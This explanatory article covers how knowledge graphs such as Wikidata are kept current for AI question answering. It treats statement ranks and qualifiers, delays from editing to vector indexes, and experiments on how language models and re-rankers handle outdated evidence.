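# Keeping knowledge graphs current for accurate AI answers: outdated facts, coverage gaps and the cost of upkeep

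## What is a knowledge graph, and how does an AI system answer from one?

A knowledge graph is a database of facts about things and the relations between them. Each fact is a statement, also called a triple, with a subject, a property and a value (France, capital, Paris). The value of one statement can be the subject of another, so the statements form a network, and a program can move from France to its capital, then to the capital's mayor, then to the mayor's place of birth. Search engines and voice assistants have used such graphs for years, and large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, now use them too. Engineers use the term "grounding" for when a model draws on an outside source at the time of the question, rather than relying only on what it retained from training.

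The idea of giving machines a store of explicit facts is older than the term "knowledge graph". In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, whose staff wrote common-sense knowledge by hand in a logical language. Two projects launched in 2007 used the web instead. DBpedia, which began at the Free University of Berlin and Leipzig University, automatically extracts statements from parts of Wikipedia such as the fact boxes beside articles. Freebase, from the American company Metaweb, combined similar data with contributions from the public. Google bought Metaweb in 2010 and in May 2012 launched its own Knowledge Graph, based partly on Freebase data, to show facts directly on the search results page. That product made the term popular, and by May 2020 it held 500 billion facts about five billion entities. Google has published no official account of how it works. Wikidata opened in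 October 2012 as a sister project of Wikipedia and later took in data from Freebase, which Google closed in 2016.

Wikidata is among the largest knowledge graphs that anyone can inspect, copy and edit. In October 2026 it held more than 123 million entities. Volunteers maintain the contents, and Wikimedia Deutschland, the German branch of the Wikimedia movement, develops most of the software. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa have used the data, and according to *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large open collection of training text, Google uses it to distinguish between the meanings of ambiguous search terms. Isaac Johnson, a researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, found in 2020 that Wikidata affected the content of about 5% of English Wikipedia articles, far below the 61% indicated by earlier statistics.

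### One office-holder in Wikidata

Wikidata has a numbered item for each thing it describes and a numbered property for each kind of relation. Item numbers start with Q and property numbers with P. In one example from Wikidata's *Help:Qualifiers*, the item is Louis XIV of France (Q7742), the property is "position held" (P39), and the value is "King of France and Navarre", which is also an item. Those three parts make a complete statement, but they don't include when Louis held the position. Two qualifiers, which are extra details attached to the statement, give a start time of 14 May 1643 and an end time of 1 September 1715.

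A statement can also have references, which give the source of its value. *Wikidated 1.0* (Schmelzeisen, Dima and Staab, 2021) shows the Wikidata entry for the writer Douglas Adams, where the date of birth has a reference to Encyclopædia Britannica Online.

The last part is the rank, which software uses to choose among several values. A new statement starts at normal rank. Under the rules in Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, editors give preferred rank to the most current value or the one that best represents consensus, so in a city's list of mayors the present mayor gets preferred rank and the former ones stay at normal. Deprecated rank is for errors and for beliefs that were never correct, such as the Earth being the centre of the universe. It is wrong for a former mayor, because the statement is still true for that mayor's term and only needs an end time.

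When a government changes, editors therefore have to add the new prime minister to the country's item with a start time, add an end time to the predecessor's statement, and move the preferred rank to the new statement. The property page for *head of state (P35)* has a matching instruction for presidents and monarchs, which says that editors should give the current value the best rank if the state still exists. Editors are not forced to do this, because Wikidata's constraints, the rules that describe how a property should look, produce warnings but do not block edits.

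### Valid time and recorded time

Each fact in a graph has two dates, and much of the trouble with upkeep comes from the gap between them. Valid time is when the fact became true. Recorded time, which database researchers call transaction time, is when somebody entered it in the graph. Polleres, Pernisch and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Knowledge Evolve in Open Knowledge Graphs?*, illustrate the difference with paintings. Picasso painted *Guernica* in May and June 1937, and its Wikidata item dates from 28 November 2012. A Rembrandt portrait of 1632 entered Wikidata only in February 2020, after experts confirmed it was authentic, so any count of Rembrandt's paintings from Wikidata before then was too low.

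The delay does little harm for a painting's date of origin, because the year 1632 will not change, but a painting's location can. *Guernica* was shown in Paris in 1937 and in New York in 1939, and it has hung in the Museo Reina Sofía in Madrid since 1992, so the right answer to "Where is *Guernica*?" depends on when the question is asked.

Wikidata stores valid time in a statement's qualifiers, if an editor supplied it, and recorded time in the item's edit history, where every change creates a new revision with its time and author. As Polleres and colleagues point out, the version of the graph that software queries does not include the edit times of individual statements. A query can therefore show that a minister's term began in 2015, but not whether anyone has looked at that statement since.

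### A missing statement means unknown

Databases of a closed domain, such as a firm's payroll, usually follow the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement missing from the database as false. For example, a person who is not on the payroll is assumed not to be an employee. Most large knowledge graphs follow the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement may be true or false and the graph alone cannot establish which.

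*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example graph in which Marie Curie's only citizenship is Polish. Asking whether she was an Australian citizen gives "no" under a closed-world reading, which happens to be right. But the graph also lacks her Russian and French citizenships, so the same reading would wrongly give "no" for those. An open-world reading gives "unknown" in all three cases.

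Taken strictly, this caution never allows the answer "no". In an example from the survey *Machine Knowledge* (2020), even a graph with 500 songs by Bob Dylan leaves open whether he wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, unless the graph names another composer. Schmelzeisen and colleagues describe two special values in Wikidata that partly solve this problem. The value "none" records that a property is known to have no value, and "some" records that a value exists but is unknown. An editor can use "none" to state that a person had no children. If no editor has done so, a query about the children comes back empty, and the software that sent the query, or the model that reads the result, has to treat the empty result as "unknown". Counts are worse because a query returns a number whether or not the list is complete, as with a question from Razniewski and colleagues about how many American universities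 have a physics department.

### From graph to answer: training text

In the least direct of the four routes, developers turn statements into sentences and add them to a model's training text, and the model may later reproduce the facts from memory. Google made an early collection, KELM, with 15 million synthetic sentences from English-language statements. *Common Corpus* covers all of Wikidata in some 300 languages with a simpler method that replaces each identifier with its name. For example, the triple Q41309, P27, Q171150 becomes "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary".

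That sentence has no date. A reader knows that Liszt is dead and that the kingdom is gone, but a similar sentence about a head of government would read the same during the term and after it. The text also stays the same after training, even if editors change the graph.

### From graph to answer: a SPARQL query

SPARQL is the standard language for querying graphs of this type. A system that uses it translates the user's question into SPARQL, sends the query to Wikidata's query service, and puts the result into words. The query is live, so the answer comes from the graph's current contents rather than a saved copy.

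Take "Who is the prime minister of Canada?" The system first has to find the identifiers: Canada is Q16, and the property is "head of government", P6, which serves for mayors as well as prime ministers. The query is then one line, on the pattern of the "current mayor of Berlin" example in Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single best value*:

```
SELECT ?pm WHERE { wd:Q16 wdt:P6 ?pm . }
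```

The query looks up Canada's values for head of government. The prefix `wdt:` selects only the statements of best rank, which means the preferred ones if there are any and otherwise all the normal ones. It also drops the qualifiers, so the query ignores start and end times.

A longer query can use the end times and leave the preferred rank aside:

```
SELECT ?pm WHERE {
  wd:Q16 p:P6 ?term .
  ?term ps:P6 ?pm .
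  MINUS { ?term wikibase:rank wikibase:DeprecatedRank }
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?term pq:P582 ?end }
}
```

This one finds every term of office that has no end time (P582), apart from statements that editors have deprecated.

Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025. The table shows what each query would return under the ranking rules after that handover, depending on which edits volunteers had made. These results hold if all earlier prime ministers have normal rank and an end time.

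| State of the entry after the handover | Short query (best rank) | Longer query (no end time) |
|---|---|---|
| Trudeau's term closed, Carney preferred | Carney | Carney |
| Carney not entered, Trudeau's term open and preferred | Trudeau | Trudeau |
| Carney entered at normal rank, Trudeau's term open and still preferred | Trudeau | Both |
| Carney entered as preferred, Trudeau's term open and still preferred | Both | Both |
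| Trudeau's term closed but still preferred, Carney at normal rank | Trudeau | Carney |
| Trudeau's term closed, nobody preferred | Every prime minister on the list | Carney |

If nobody has closed the previous term, the result depends on the ranks. If both statements are preferred, a fault that Wikidata tells editors to look for, the short query returns both names, which gives the model a sign that something is wrong. If only Trudeau is preferred, the result is more dangerous, because the query returns just the wrong name with no sign of an error, even though the right name is in the graph.

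The longer query can also be wrong, because it assumes that a term with no end time is continuing. The end time may be missing because the person is still in office or because no editor has added it, and the query handles both cases the same way. This is a closed-world assumption, which treats unrecorded facts as false, applied to an open-world graph, where unrecorded facts may be true.

Writing the query is a source of error too. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026), in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge*, describe an open-source system for translating questions into queries that came first among eight systems, with up to 59% higher accuracy than the runner-up. But translating in a single step suits questions that name the things they refer to. Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026), in *Wikidata Search Traces*, argue that it becomes fragile when a question identifies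 its answer through things it doesn't name. For example, a user might ask about a race at a venue and describe the venue only by its type. The system then has to find out which venues fit before it can write the rest of the query.

### From graph to answer: vector search

A user may not know the name Wikidata uses for an item. Vector search deals with this by turning each item's description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the question in the same way and looks for the items with the closest vectors. In *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026), the software finds candidate items in Wikidata's public vector database, then fetches their labels and connected statements through a separate Wikidata interface. The model receives those statements together with the question. This is a form of retrieval-augmented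 generation (RAG), in which a system fetches relevant text or statements for the model to use in its answer.

For the Canadian question, vector search would help find the item for Canada or for the office of prime minister, but it can't choose between two office-holders. That choice depends on which statements the system fetches and whether it also fetches their ranks and end times.

### From graph to answer: tool calls

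With tool calls, the model chooses what to look up and uses the result to choose its next step. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced by the AI company Anthropic, gives models a uniform way to use outside tools. Wikidata has had an MCP server since October 2025. According to Wikidata's *MCP* page, the server's tools search for items and properties by keyword and vector, list an item's statements, show an item's place in the class hierarchy, and run SPARQL queries, so this route can include the previous two. The model is meant to explore Wikidata before writing a query because many models write correct SPARQL syntax without a deeper understanding of Wikidata's data model, according to Wikimedia's conference session *Wikidata MCP*.

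The tool `get_statements` gives a quick overview of an item but leaves out qualifiers, including start and end times. It also leaves out deprecated values, but this doesn't filter out former prime ministers, whose statements should not be deprecated. Its description mentions no filter for preferred rank, so a model that relies on the overview alone may get a list of former and current office-holders with nothing to tell them apart. To get the dates, the model has to make a second call, to `get_statement_values`, which returns the qualifiers for one property of one item.

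Chenene and colleagues tested how well models manage such exploration. They gave two models 13 functions for searching a snapshot of Wikidata from February 2026 and set them 100 questions, half about a single entity and half requiring several linked steps. With ordinary tool calls, in which every result goes straight into the model's conversation, gpt-6-luna answered 49 correctly and the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B answered 60. The researchers then let the models call the same functions from Python code, keep the results in variables and read only selected parts. The scores rose to 61 and 74, although the two set-ups allowed different numbers of calls to the graph, which may have affected the comparison. Most of the gain came on the 50 linked questions, where long results pile up. On these, gpt-6-luna's score rose from 9 to 19 and Qwen3.8-27B's from 20 to 28.

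On the single-entity questions, which are more like the one about the prime minister, each model answered 40 out of 50 correctly with ordinary tool calls. The expected answers came from the same frozen snapshot that the models searched, so outdated facts cannot explain the ten questions each model missed.

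## How do facts in a graph become outdated, and where do delays build up?

That experiment avoided outdated facts by using a frozen snapshot, but systems in everyday use don't have that protection. Their answers become outdated because of two delays. The first is the time between a fact changing in the world and somebody updating the graph. The second is the time between that edit and its arrival in the copy that an AI system reads, which may be a snapshot, a search index computed from a snapshot, or text in a model's training data. Each delay needs its own fix, such as more volunteers for the first and faster indexing for the second.

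Many facts do not go out of date. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022), in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, note that the founders of the carmaker Tesla will stay the same, while its board members will change. Entries hardly ever need updating if they describe dead people, chemical compounds (Wikidata has a million or more) or groups of living things, such as species and families (nearly three million). Records that something does not exist can go out of date, however. If an editor has entered "none" for a person's children, that statement becomes false when the person has a child.

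### Most edits do not follow a change in the world

An edit to a knowledge graph can have three causes. The world may have changed, an editor may have added something that was already true, such as Einstein's education, or an editor may have corrected a value that was wrong or imprecise. Edit counts, such as Wikidata's 20 million in February 2021, therefore don't show on their own whether a graph is keeping up.

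Shrinivasan and Razniewski first sorted the 27 changes made in 2018 to the entry for the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Only two reflected a change in his life, one of them his move to the club Juventus. Ten added facts that were already true but missing, such as who his father was. The other 15 were corrections, including a change of height from 185 cm to 185.4 cm.

They then took 2,533 Premier League footballers, whose entries had 4,429 changes in 2020, sampled 50 changes for each of four properties, and labelled all 200 by hand.

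| Property | Change in the world | Late addition | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of sports team | 17% | 47% | 35% |
| Award won | 15% | 58% | 26% |
| Participated in | 2% | 67% | 31% |
| Country for sport | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| All four | 9% | 62% | 29% |

The 9% in the bottom row gives each property equal weight, so it is not the share of all 4,429 changes. Footballers in one league also may not be typical of Wikidata. But even for a player's club, which changes often, only about one edit in six followed a real-world change.

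A high edit count therefore does not show that an entry is current. One player's entry might get 30 edits in a year, all to birthplace, height and old awards, and still be outdated because the player's new club is missing. Another player's entry might be current after a single edit that records a transfer.

### Three tests for a real change

Nobody can label millions of edits by hand, so Shrinivasan and Razniewski looked for a rule that software could apply. They set aside edits that alter or remove an existing value, since those are mostly corrections. That leaves additions, which may be real changes or late entries, and they tried three ways of telling them apart:

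- **Date:** the new value has a date that falls within the period under study. A club with a start date of 2018 counts as a change between 2017 and 2020.
- **Existing list:** the property already had at least one value. This test assumes that a list with something in it was complete, so anything new must be a new event.
- **Separate days:** the new values did not all arrive on the same day, because editors often fill in old facts in one batch.

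They scored each test against the hand labels. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are real. Recall is the share of all real changes that the test flags. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Existing list | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
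| Separate days | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The existing-list test fails because lists in Wikidata are often incomplete. More than three-quarters of the additions it picked out were not real changes. The separate-days test does even worse, and the researchers suggest this is because a real event can prompt someone to make a batch of edits.

The date test works well, but the 200 labels include only about 18 real changes, so its scores could easily have come out somewhat different. It also needs dates, which are rare outside a few properties. At least one club had a date for 99% of the footballers, but number of matches played, the property with the next best date coverage, had dates for only 3.9%. The missing dates did little harm in this sample because the properties without them hardly changed.

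It also treats some slow updates as late additions. If a player changed clubs in December 2019 and an editor recorded it in January 2020, the date of the move falls outside a study of 2020, even though the entry had shown the wrong club for weeks.

Shrinivasan and Razniewski also tried using edit counts directly to identify which properties are changeable. They compared the results with their own judgement for five classes of entity. The F1 score was 0 for footballers and no higher than 0.48 for any class. Counting how many values a property has gave scores between 0.84 and 0.91 for four of the five classes. The reasoning behind this method is that a person with six employers, for example, has probably changed jobs.

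### Predicting which entries have changed

If software could predict which entries had changed since their last review, editors could check those first, and an AI system could attach a warning to answers that are prone to change. Shrinivasan and Razniewski trained simple statistical models (logistic regression) to decide whether a property of an entity had changed between 2017 and 2020. They tried several kinds of evidence, including the entity's age, its other statements in Wikidata, and the words in its Wikipedia article.

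The words in the article were the best predictor for every property. For footballers' clubs they gave an F1 score of 0.83, the highest of any of these prediction models. Words such as "contract" and "sign" suggested a move, while "manager" and "coach" suggested that the player had retired. The score was 0.73 for politicians' positions, 0.72 for actors' awards and 0.64 for the head coaches of football clubs. The researchers scored about 0.80 when they made the same judgement themselves for 50 footballers, mostly by reading the Wikipedia articles.

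The models detect changes that have already happened more than they forecast new ones. Their input is the latest version of each Wikipedia article, which often states the change outright. If Wikipedia's editors have also missed the change, the models lack the best evidence for it.

The test set was also easier than a real graph, because half of its entries had changed. If only 100 of 1,000 entries had changed, then at the rates for footballers' clubs the model would find 85 of them but also flag about 180 of the 900 unchanged entries. Only about a third of its flags would be right, and the F1 score would fall to about 0.47. The flags would still be useful to an editor, since only one in ten entries picked at random would need updating.

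The labels are a deeper problem. Shrinivasan and Razniewski could not check thousands of entities by hand, so they used the date test to decide which ones had changed. If a player had moved but nobody had recorded the move in Wikidata, the entry was labelled "no change", so the training data mislabel the entries that most need finding. They acknowledge that missing updates add noise to their data.

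### How long does the first delay last?

In principle, the first delay is easy to measure by subtracting valid time from recorded time. In an example Shrinivasan and Razniewski use to explain their notation, Ronaldo's move to Madrid has a valid time of 2010 and a recorded time of 2012, a delay of two years. His move to Turin has 2018 for both, so the delay is roughly zero.

Facts older than the graph make the average delay look too long. Wikidata opened in October 2012, so a fact from 2010 could not have been entered on time, and a fair measure has to leave out such facts. The average also misses changes that nobody has entered yet, because they have no recorded time. These are the worst cases, so leaving them out makes the average delay look too short.

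The 200 labels cover causes but not delays, so they can't be used to calculate an average lag for Wikidata. But Shrinivasan and Razniewski observe that volunteers often create entries in one concerted effort and then leave them untouched for months or years.

DBpedia has an extra step, because its software extracts statements from Wikipedia. An outdated fact box in a Wikipedia article leads to an outdated statement in DBpedia until an editor corrects the article and the software extracts the correction. The project has also run a service, DBpedia Live, that processes Wikipedia's edits as they arrive. This shortens the wait for extraction, but not the wait for an editor.

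### The 2025 check of German Wikipedia

In July 2025, the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung published a check of more than 1,000 randomly chosen articles in the German Wikipedia, which made it clearer how often Wikipedia is out of date. According to heise online's *Wikipedia criticized for many errors and outdated information*, reporters first used AI to look for suspicious passages, and the newspaper's archive staff then examined the results. An article was counted as defective only if two human reviewers were convinced that something in it was wrong.

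*How reliable are German Wikipedia articles?* (Nieberg, 2026) reports faults in 40% of the articles checked. At least 20% of the articles contained information that was out of date, and almost as many contained information that had never been correct, so faster updating would have fixed only about half of the problem. Readers could recognise the fault at once in only half of the outdated articles.

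These are shares of articles with at least one fault. An article may contain hundreds of facts, so the share of outdated facts must be much lower. For a sample of this size, chance could move the 20% figure by two or three percentage points either way. If 20% of the roughly three million articles in the German edition are out of date, that is about 600,000 articles, but only around 8,000 had a notice warning readers.

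Some of the outdated facts were very old. *How bad (or good) is Wikipedia?* (Smallbones and Kolbe, 2025), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, mentions a count of Levi's shops that dated from 2009. Another Wikipedia article named the wrong peak as Sweden's highest point. Melting ice had left Kebnekaise's southern summit lower than its northern one, and English Wikipedia already had this right.

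The newspaper also made mistakes, and later admitted that it had wrongly faulted an article about the route of the A99 road in Scotland. The discrepancy over the birth year of the politician Angelica Balabanoff arose because a biographer had found that she gave different years at different times.

Within about two weeks of publication, volunteers had dealt with roughly a quarter of the listed issues. Some of the faults had been there for years, so finding them seems to have been a bigger obstacle than fixing them. German Wikipedia has about half as many volunteers as in 2008 and about four times as many articles, or about eight times as many articles per volunteer.

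Editors also give some articles more attention than others. The organisational researcher Leonhard Dobusch told the newspaper that editors usually improve an article quickly when it suddenly attracts wide interest. But the newspaper found that almost 90% of page views go to the 99% of articles that are not in the public spotlight. A single average lag would hide the difference between a famous politician's entry, which editors may update the same day, and a company's shop count, which they may leave unchanged for 16 years.

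### The second delay: from the graph to the copy

On 11 March 2021 the question-answering system QAnswer still named Donald Trump as president of the United States, 50 days after Joe Biden took office. Shrinivasan and Razniewski give this as an example of what can happen when an application relies on snapshots. Wikidata's editors are unlikely to have missed a change in so prominent an office. But the wrong name does not prove that a snapshot was the cause, because a live query can give the same answer if an entry's ranks are wrong.

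Wikidata's own vector database is a larger case. When it opened on 1 October 2025, its newest data was already 378 days old. The vectors came from a snapshot that covered data up to 18 September 2024, according to The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers*. Wikimedia Deutschland had promised in its launch announcement, *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), that the data would be "Always up to date", since volunteers maintain Wikidata every day.

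Refreshing such an index takes several steps. In an interview for Stack Overflow's *Even GenAI uses Wikipedia as a source* (2026), the project's manager, Philippe Saadé, explained that most embedding models, which produce the vectors, work on text, so the team first had to convert each item in the snapshot into text. The text for Douglas Adams, for example, starts with his name, description and other names, then lists statements such as his occupations and place of birth. Software splits long entries into pieces, and the embedding model converts each piece into a vector. An edit to Wikidata doesn't reach the index until somebody repeats this process for the edited item.

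Wikidata's official project page, *Vector Database*, still gives September 2024 as the date of the data, with scheduled updates planned for future versions. Its change log runs to April 2026 and includes new languages and infrastructure but no newer snapshot. The page now seems to be out of date. In *Add Wikidata Vector Database to WMF infrastructure for easy access*, a request on Phabricator, Wikimedia's task tracker for developers, a user of the data wrote that a build from a May 2026 snapshot arrived on 17 July 2026.

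That user does not appear to belong to the project team, so the report is weaker evidence than an official notice, but its dates are specific. If they are right, the September 2024 data stayed in use for 22 months after its cut-off. The replacement data was at least 47 days old when it arrived and more than six months old by early December 2026.

### Finding an item and reading its values

How much this matters depends on what a developer takes from the index. Saadé told The Verge that a vector is "like a general idea of an item", so a small edit to the item makes little difference. This is mostly right for finding an item, since the vector for Canada still leads to Canada after a change of prime minister.

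Reading the prime minister's name from the same old text would be a mistake. Wikidata describes the search results as starting points, not direct answers, and recommends using the index to get the identifiers of relevant items, then fetching their latest data from Wikidata. The project's operators gave the same advice at the launch, according to heise online's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*. A system that follows this advice avoids the second delay for the values it fetches, but users may be unable to tell it from one that answers from stored text and is still subject to that delay.

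Even when a system fetches current values, an outdated index can lead it to the wrong item. Suppose a user asks where the prime minister of Canada was born. In index text from September 2024, Justin Trudeau's entry matches "prime minister of Canada" well and Mark Carney's does not, so the system might pick Trudeau and fetch an up-to-date birthplace for the wrong person. Even a small edit can change which item a description fits. The system could avoid this error by finding Canada first and then following its current "head of government" statement.

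New items are the other weak point, because a person or event added to Wikidata after the snapshot has no vector. The service also runs a keyword search through Wikidata's own interface, which can find newer items. But it then ranks the results by comparing their vectors with the question, which it can't do for items without vectors.

Developers who build their own index can also shorten the wait. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, offers snapshots, lookups of single items, and a feed of changes either live or in hourly batches, according to its *Wikidata API*. Each change in the live feed includes the item's full data (Wikimedia Enterprise, *Wikidata API endpoints*), so a developer could recompute only the changed items instead of waiting to rebuild the whole index. Developers can also do without a separate index by sending live queries to Wikidata's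 public query service, whose software Wikimedia is working to replace.

### Adding up the delays

As a hypothetical example of how the two delays add up, suppose that an editor enters a change two days after it happens. A developer takes a snapshot every week and rebuilds the search index from the latest snapshot every 90 days.

A change that arrives just after a snapshot waits a full week for the next one, and a change that arrives just before it waits hardly at all. The average wait is half the interval, or 3.5 days. By the same reasoning, the average wait for the index is 45 days. If L is the edit lag, S the time between snapshots and R the time between rebuilds, then:

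average delay = L + S/2 + R/2 = 2 + 3.5 + 45 = 50.5 days

The index accounts for 89% of the total. If editors worked twice as fast, the average would fall by only one day. The table shows the effect of changing other parts of the chain.

| Set-up | Edit lag | Wait for snapshot | Wait for index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index rebuilt every 90 days | 2 days | 3.5 days | 45 days | 50.5 days |
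| Index rebuilt every week | 2 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 9 days |
| Index used only to find the item, value fetched live | 2 days | none | none | 2 days |
| Index rebuilt every 90 days, neglected entry | 730 days | 3.5 days | 45 days | 778.5 days |

If an office changes hands every four years, a 50.5-day delay makes the copy wrong about 3.5% of the time. The share of wrong answers could be higher, because people probably ask about an office most often just after it changes hands.

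The sum leaves out the time to build the index, which can be long. If the dates for the Wikidata vector database are right, its two snapshots were about 20 months apart. An edit made between them waited about ten months on average for the second snapshot, then at least another 47 days for the new build.

The index hardly matters in the last row of the table, because nobody edited the entry for two years. A developer can look up the rebuild schedule but usually has to guess the edit lag, which varies greatly between entries. This is one reason to schedule checks by how often each kind of fact changes.

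## What happens to an answer when the evidence is outdated?

An outdated copy causes harm only when somebody asks about a fact that has changed. A model that receives only the old value will often repeat it. In other cases, the correct value is also available, either in another retrieved passage or in what the model learned in training, and the model has to choose between the two. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that models often choose wrongly, even when they are given the current fact.

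### An outdated passage beside a current one

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests how outdated evidence affects answers, using monthly copies of Wikipedia made between June and November 2024. Software compared each article with its version from a month earlier and found about 3.7 million changed pairs of sentences. Filters and a small trained model removed pairs where only the wording had changed. A language model then turned the remaining pairs into 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and an outdated one.

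In the most informative experiment, the researchers chose the passages themselves so that search errors could not affect the result. They first gave each model one passage with the current answer and two unhelpful passages on a similar subject, then added one passage with the outdated answer. The models had today's date and the date of each passage, and were told to prioritize the most current information.

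| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

Adding an outdated passage alongside the current one lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points and made wrong answers three to five times as common. In cases that were neither right nor wrong, the model declined to answer. The extra length does not explain the drop. Raising the number of unhelpful passages from two to six, with no outdated passage present, lowered accuracy by less than half a point for the largest model and about 2.5 points for the other two.

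Mixed evidence was still much better than none. Without any passages, Llama 3.1 70B answered 9% of the questions correctly and 29% wrongly, and declined the rest. Results were worst when the search found only the outdated passage. The models then tended to give the old answer confidently, whereas they were more likely to decline to answer when the search found neither version.

The models make errors partly because they misjudge which passage is current. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 93% of the time when it identified both the current passage and the outdated one, and 25% of the time when it identified neither. When it identified the outdated passage but not the current one, 36% of its answers were still wrong.

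Putting the passages in date order helps some models and harms others. With five unhelpful passages included, Llama 3.1 70B answered 86% correctly when the newest passage came first and 73% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the newest passage last (60%) than first (38%). A developer who tunes the order for one model may have to retune it after switching to another.

These figures probably overstate the problem for the best current systems, since all three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's. The outdated passages were also unusually confusing because they came from earlier versions of the same article and were almost identical to the current ones. On the open web, old information comes from many sources and looks more varied. Comparing two versions of an article also doesn't distinguish changes in the world from corrected mistakes, so some of the "outdated"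 answers may never have been true.

### Why searches return the old version

A model could avoid the conflict if the search returned only current passages. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with a search engine that held both old and new versions of the articles. The top five results included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with the outdated answer for 88%. The engine ranked documents by their words, which are nearly the same in both versions.

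The researchers then made the engine favour recent documents. The share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, to 70%. Favouring recent documents can push up new pages that do not contain the answer.

After retrieving passages, many systems use a program called a re-ranker to put the most useful ones first. An, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FRESCO*, tested whether re-rankers can tell an outdated passage from a current one. They used Wikidata to find facts that had changed since 2020, such as a football club's head coach, and took passages from versions of Wikipedia articles from different times. Each question came with one correct passage and 50 wrong ones, some outdated and others from sections of the current article that didn't contain the answer.

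The test has two versions of a question for each of 3,658 facts. One explicitly asks for the latest information ("Who is the most recent person to lead Tottenham Hotspur as its head coach?"), and the other implies it by using the present tense. The main score is roughly the average of 100 divided by the correct passage's rank, so it is 100 if that passage always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

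The 19 re-rankers scored between 24 and 66 when the question explicitly asked for current information. The best of them, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, fell from 66 to 59 when the question only implied this. Most users ask this second way, since few type "most recent" when they want to know who coaches a team.

When a re-ranker placed wrong passages above the correct one, between 84% and 98% of those passages were outdated. An and colleagues conclude that re-rankers prefer older text that closely matches the question. The percentage alone is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the pools contain one current version of an article alongside older versions and passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so outdated passages may well outnumber the other wrong ones. If 90% of the wrong passages in a pool were outdated, a re-ranker that made its mistakes at random would also produce a figure of about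 90%. The results do show that most of these errors involve outdated passages, and that matching topics well doesn't prevent them.

Some re-rankers are language models that take written instructions, and a better instruction solves much of the problem. The researchers used an automated search to improve the instruction for Qwen3-Reranker-8B, scoring each version on questions about changing facts and on ordinary questions where dates don't matter.

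| Method | Changing facts | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| Instruction tuned most strongly for changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| More balanced instruction | 77.7 | 61.0 |
| Separate score for recency (TempRALM) | 77.8 | 40.3 |

The balanced instruction raised scores on questions about changing facts by 15 points without lowering them on ordinary questions. TempRALM, an earlier method that adds a recency score to the relevance score, gained as much on changing facts but lost 20 points on ordinary questions, because it ranked new passages higher even where age was irrelevant.

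*FRESCO* gave the re-rankers a date for every passage. Web pages often have no reliable date, and a page can have a recent date even if nobody has checked the fact in question. The test also measures only how the passages are ranked, so it does not show how many final answers would improve.

### Texts from different years

People also ask about the past, and for those questions a newer text is not necessarily better. In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, Özer and Yıldız (2025) asked three models questions that named a year, such as which team the basketball player LeBron James played for in 2014. They gave the models the subject's Wikipedia article, either as it stood soon after that year or in its latest version. The latest version usually still contains the answer, but it also lists more teams and dates.

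Llama 3.1 70B answered 62% of the questions correctly from memory. It then got 24% of those same questions wrong when given the whole latest article, and 17% wrong when given the article from nearer the time. Some loss is expected, because a model's correct answers include lucky guesses that it may not repeat. With the article, the model also correctly answered many questions that it had first got wrong, so its overall accuracy rose from 62% to about 71%.

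Fetching only the relevant pieces of the article worked better than supplying all of it. With pieces of the latest version, the model kept 90% of its originally correct answers and corrected 77% of its errors.

The researchers then had the model turn the text into something like a small knowledge graph by extracting facts about the question's subject and storing each one as a subject, a relation, a value and a date. To answer, the model looked up only the entries that matched the question's subject and relation. This method made the largest difference in a second test, where the models read news articles with dates and had to list every answer that had been true at some time, such as all the teams a player had belonged to.

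| Model | All articles | Retrieved pieces | Dated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 48% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen 70B | 39% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | too long for the model | 39% | 69% |

This is some of the best evidence that structure helps with changing facts, because all three methods started from the same articles. But it doesn't directly test a graph such as Wikidata, because the model was given the question before it extracted the facts and could look for the relevant ones. Wikidata's editors have to record facts without knowing what anyone will ask. The benefit also depends on the dates, which Wikidata's quick overview tool leaves out.

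### When the model's memory disagrees with the graph

Ranks can settle a conflict between two values in a graph before either reaches the model. But the value the model receives may still conflict with what it learned in training, and the answer then depends on which of the two it uses.

In the earlier example of Canada's prime minister, a model trained in 2024 that answers from memory gives Justin Trudeau, while a live query to the graph correctly returns Mark Carney. But if a model trained in 2026 is given a copy of the graph from September 2024, its memory correctly gives Carney and the graph still lists Trudeau. Always trusting the graph or always trusting the model's memory would therefore produce a wrong answer in one of the two cases.

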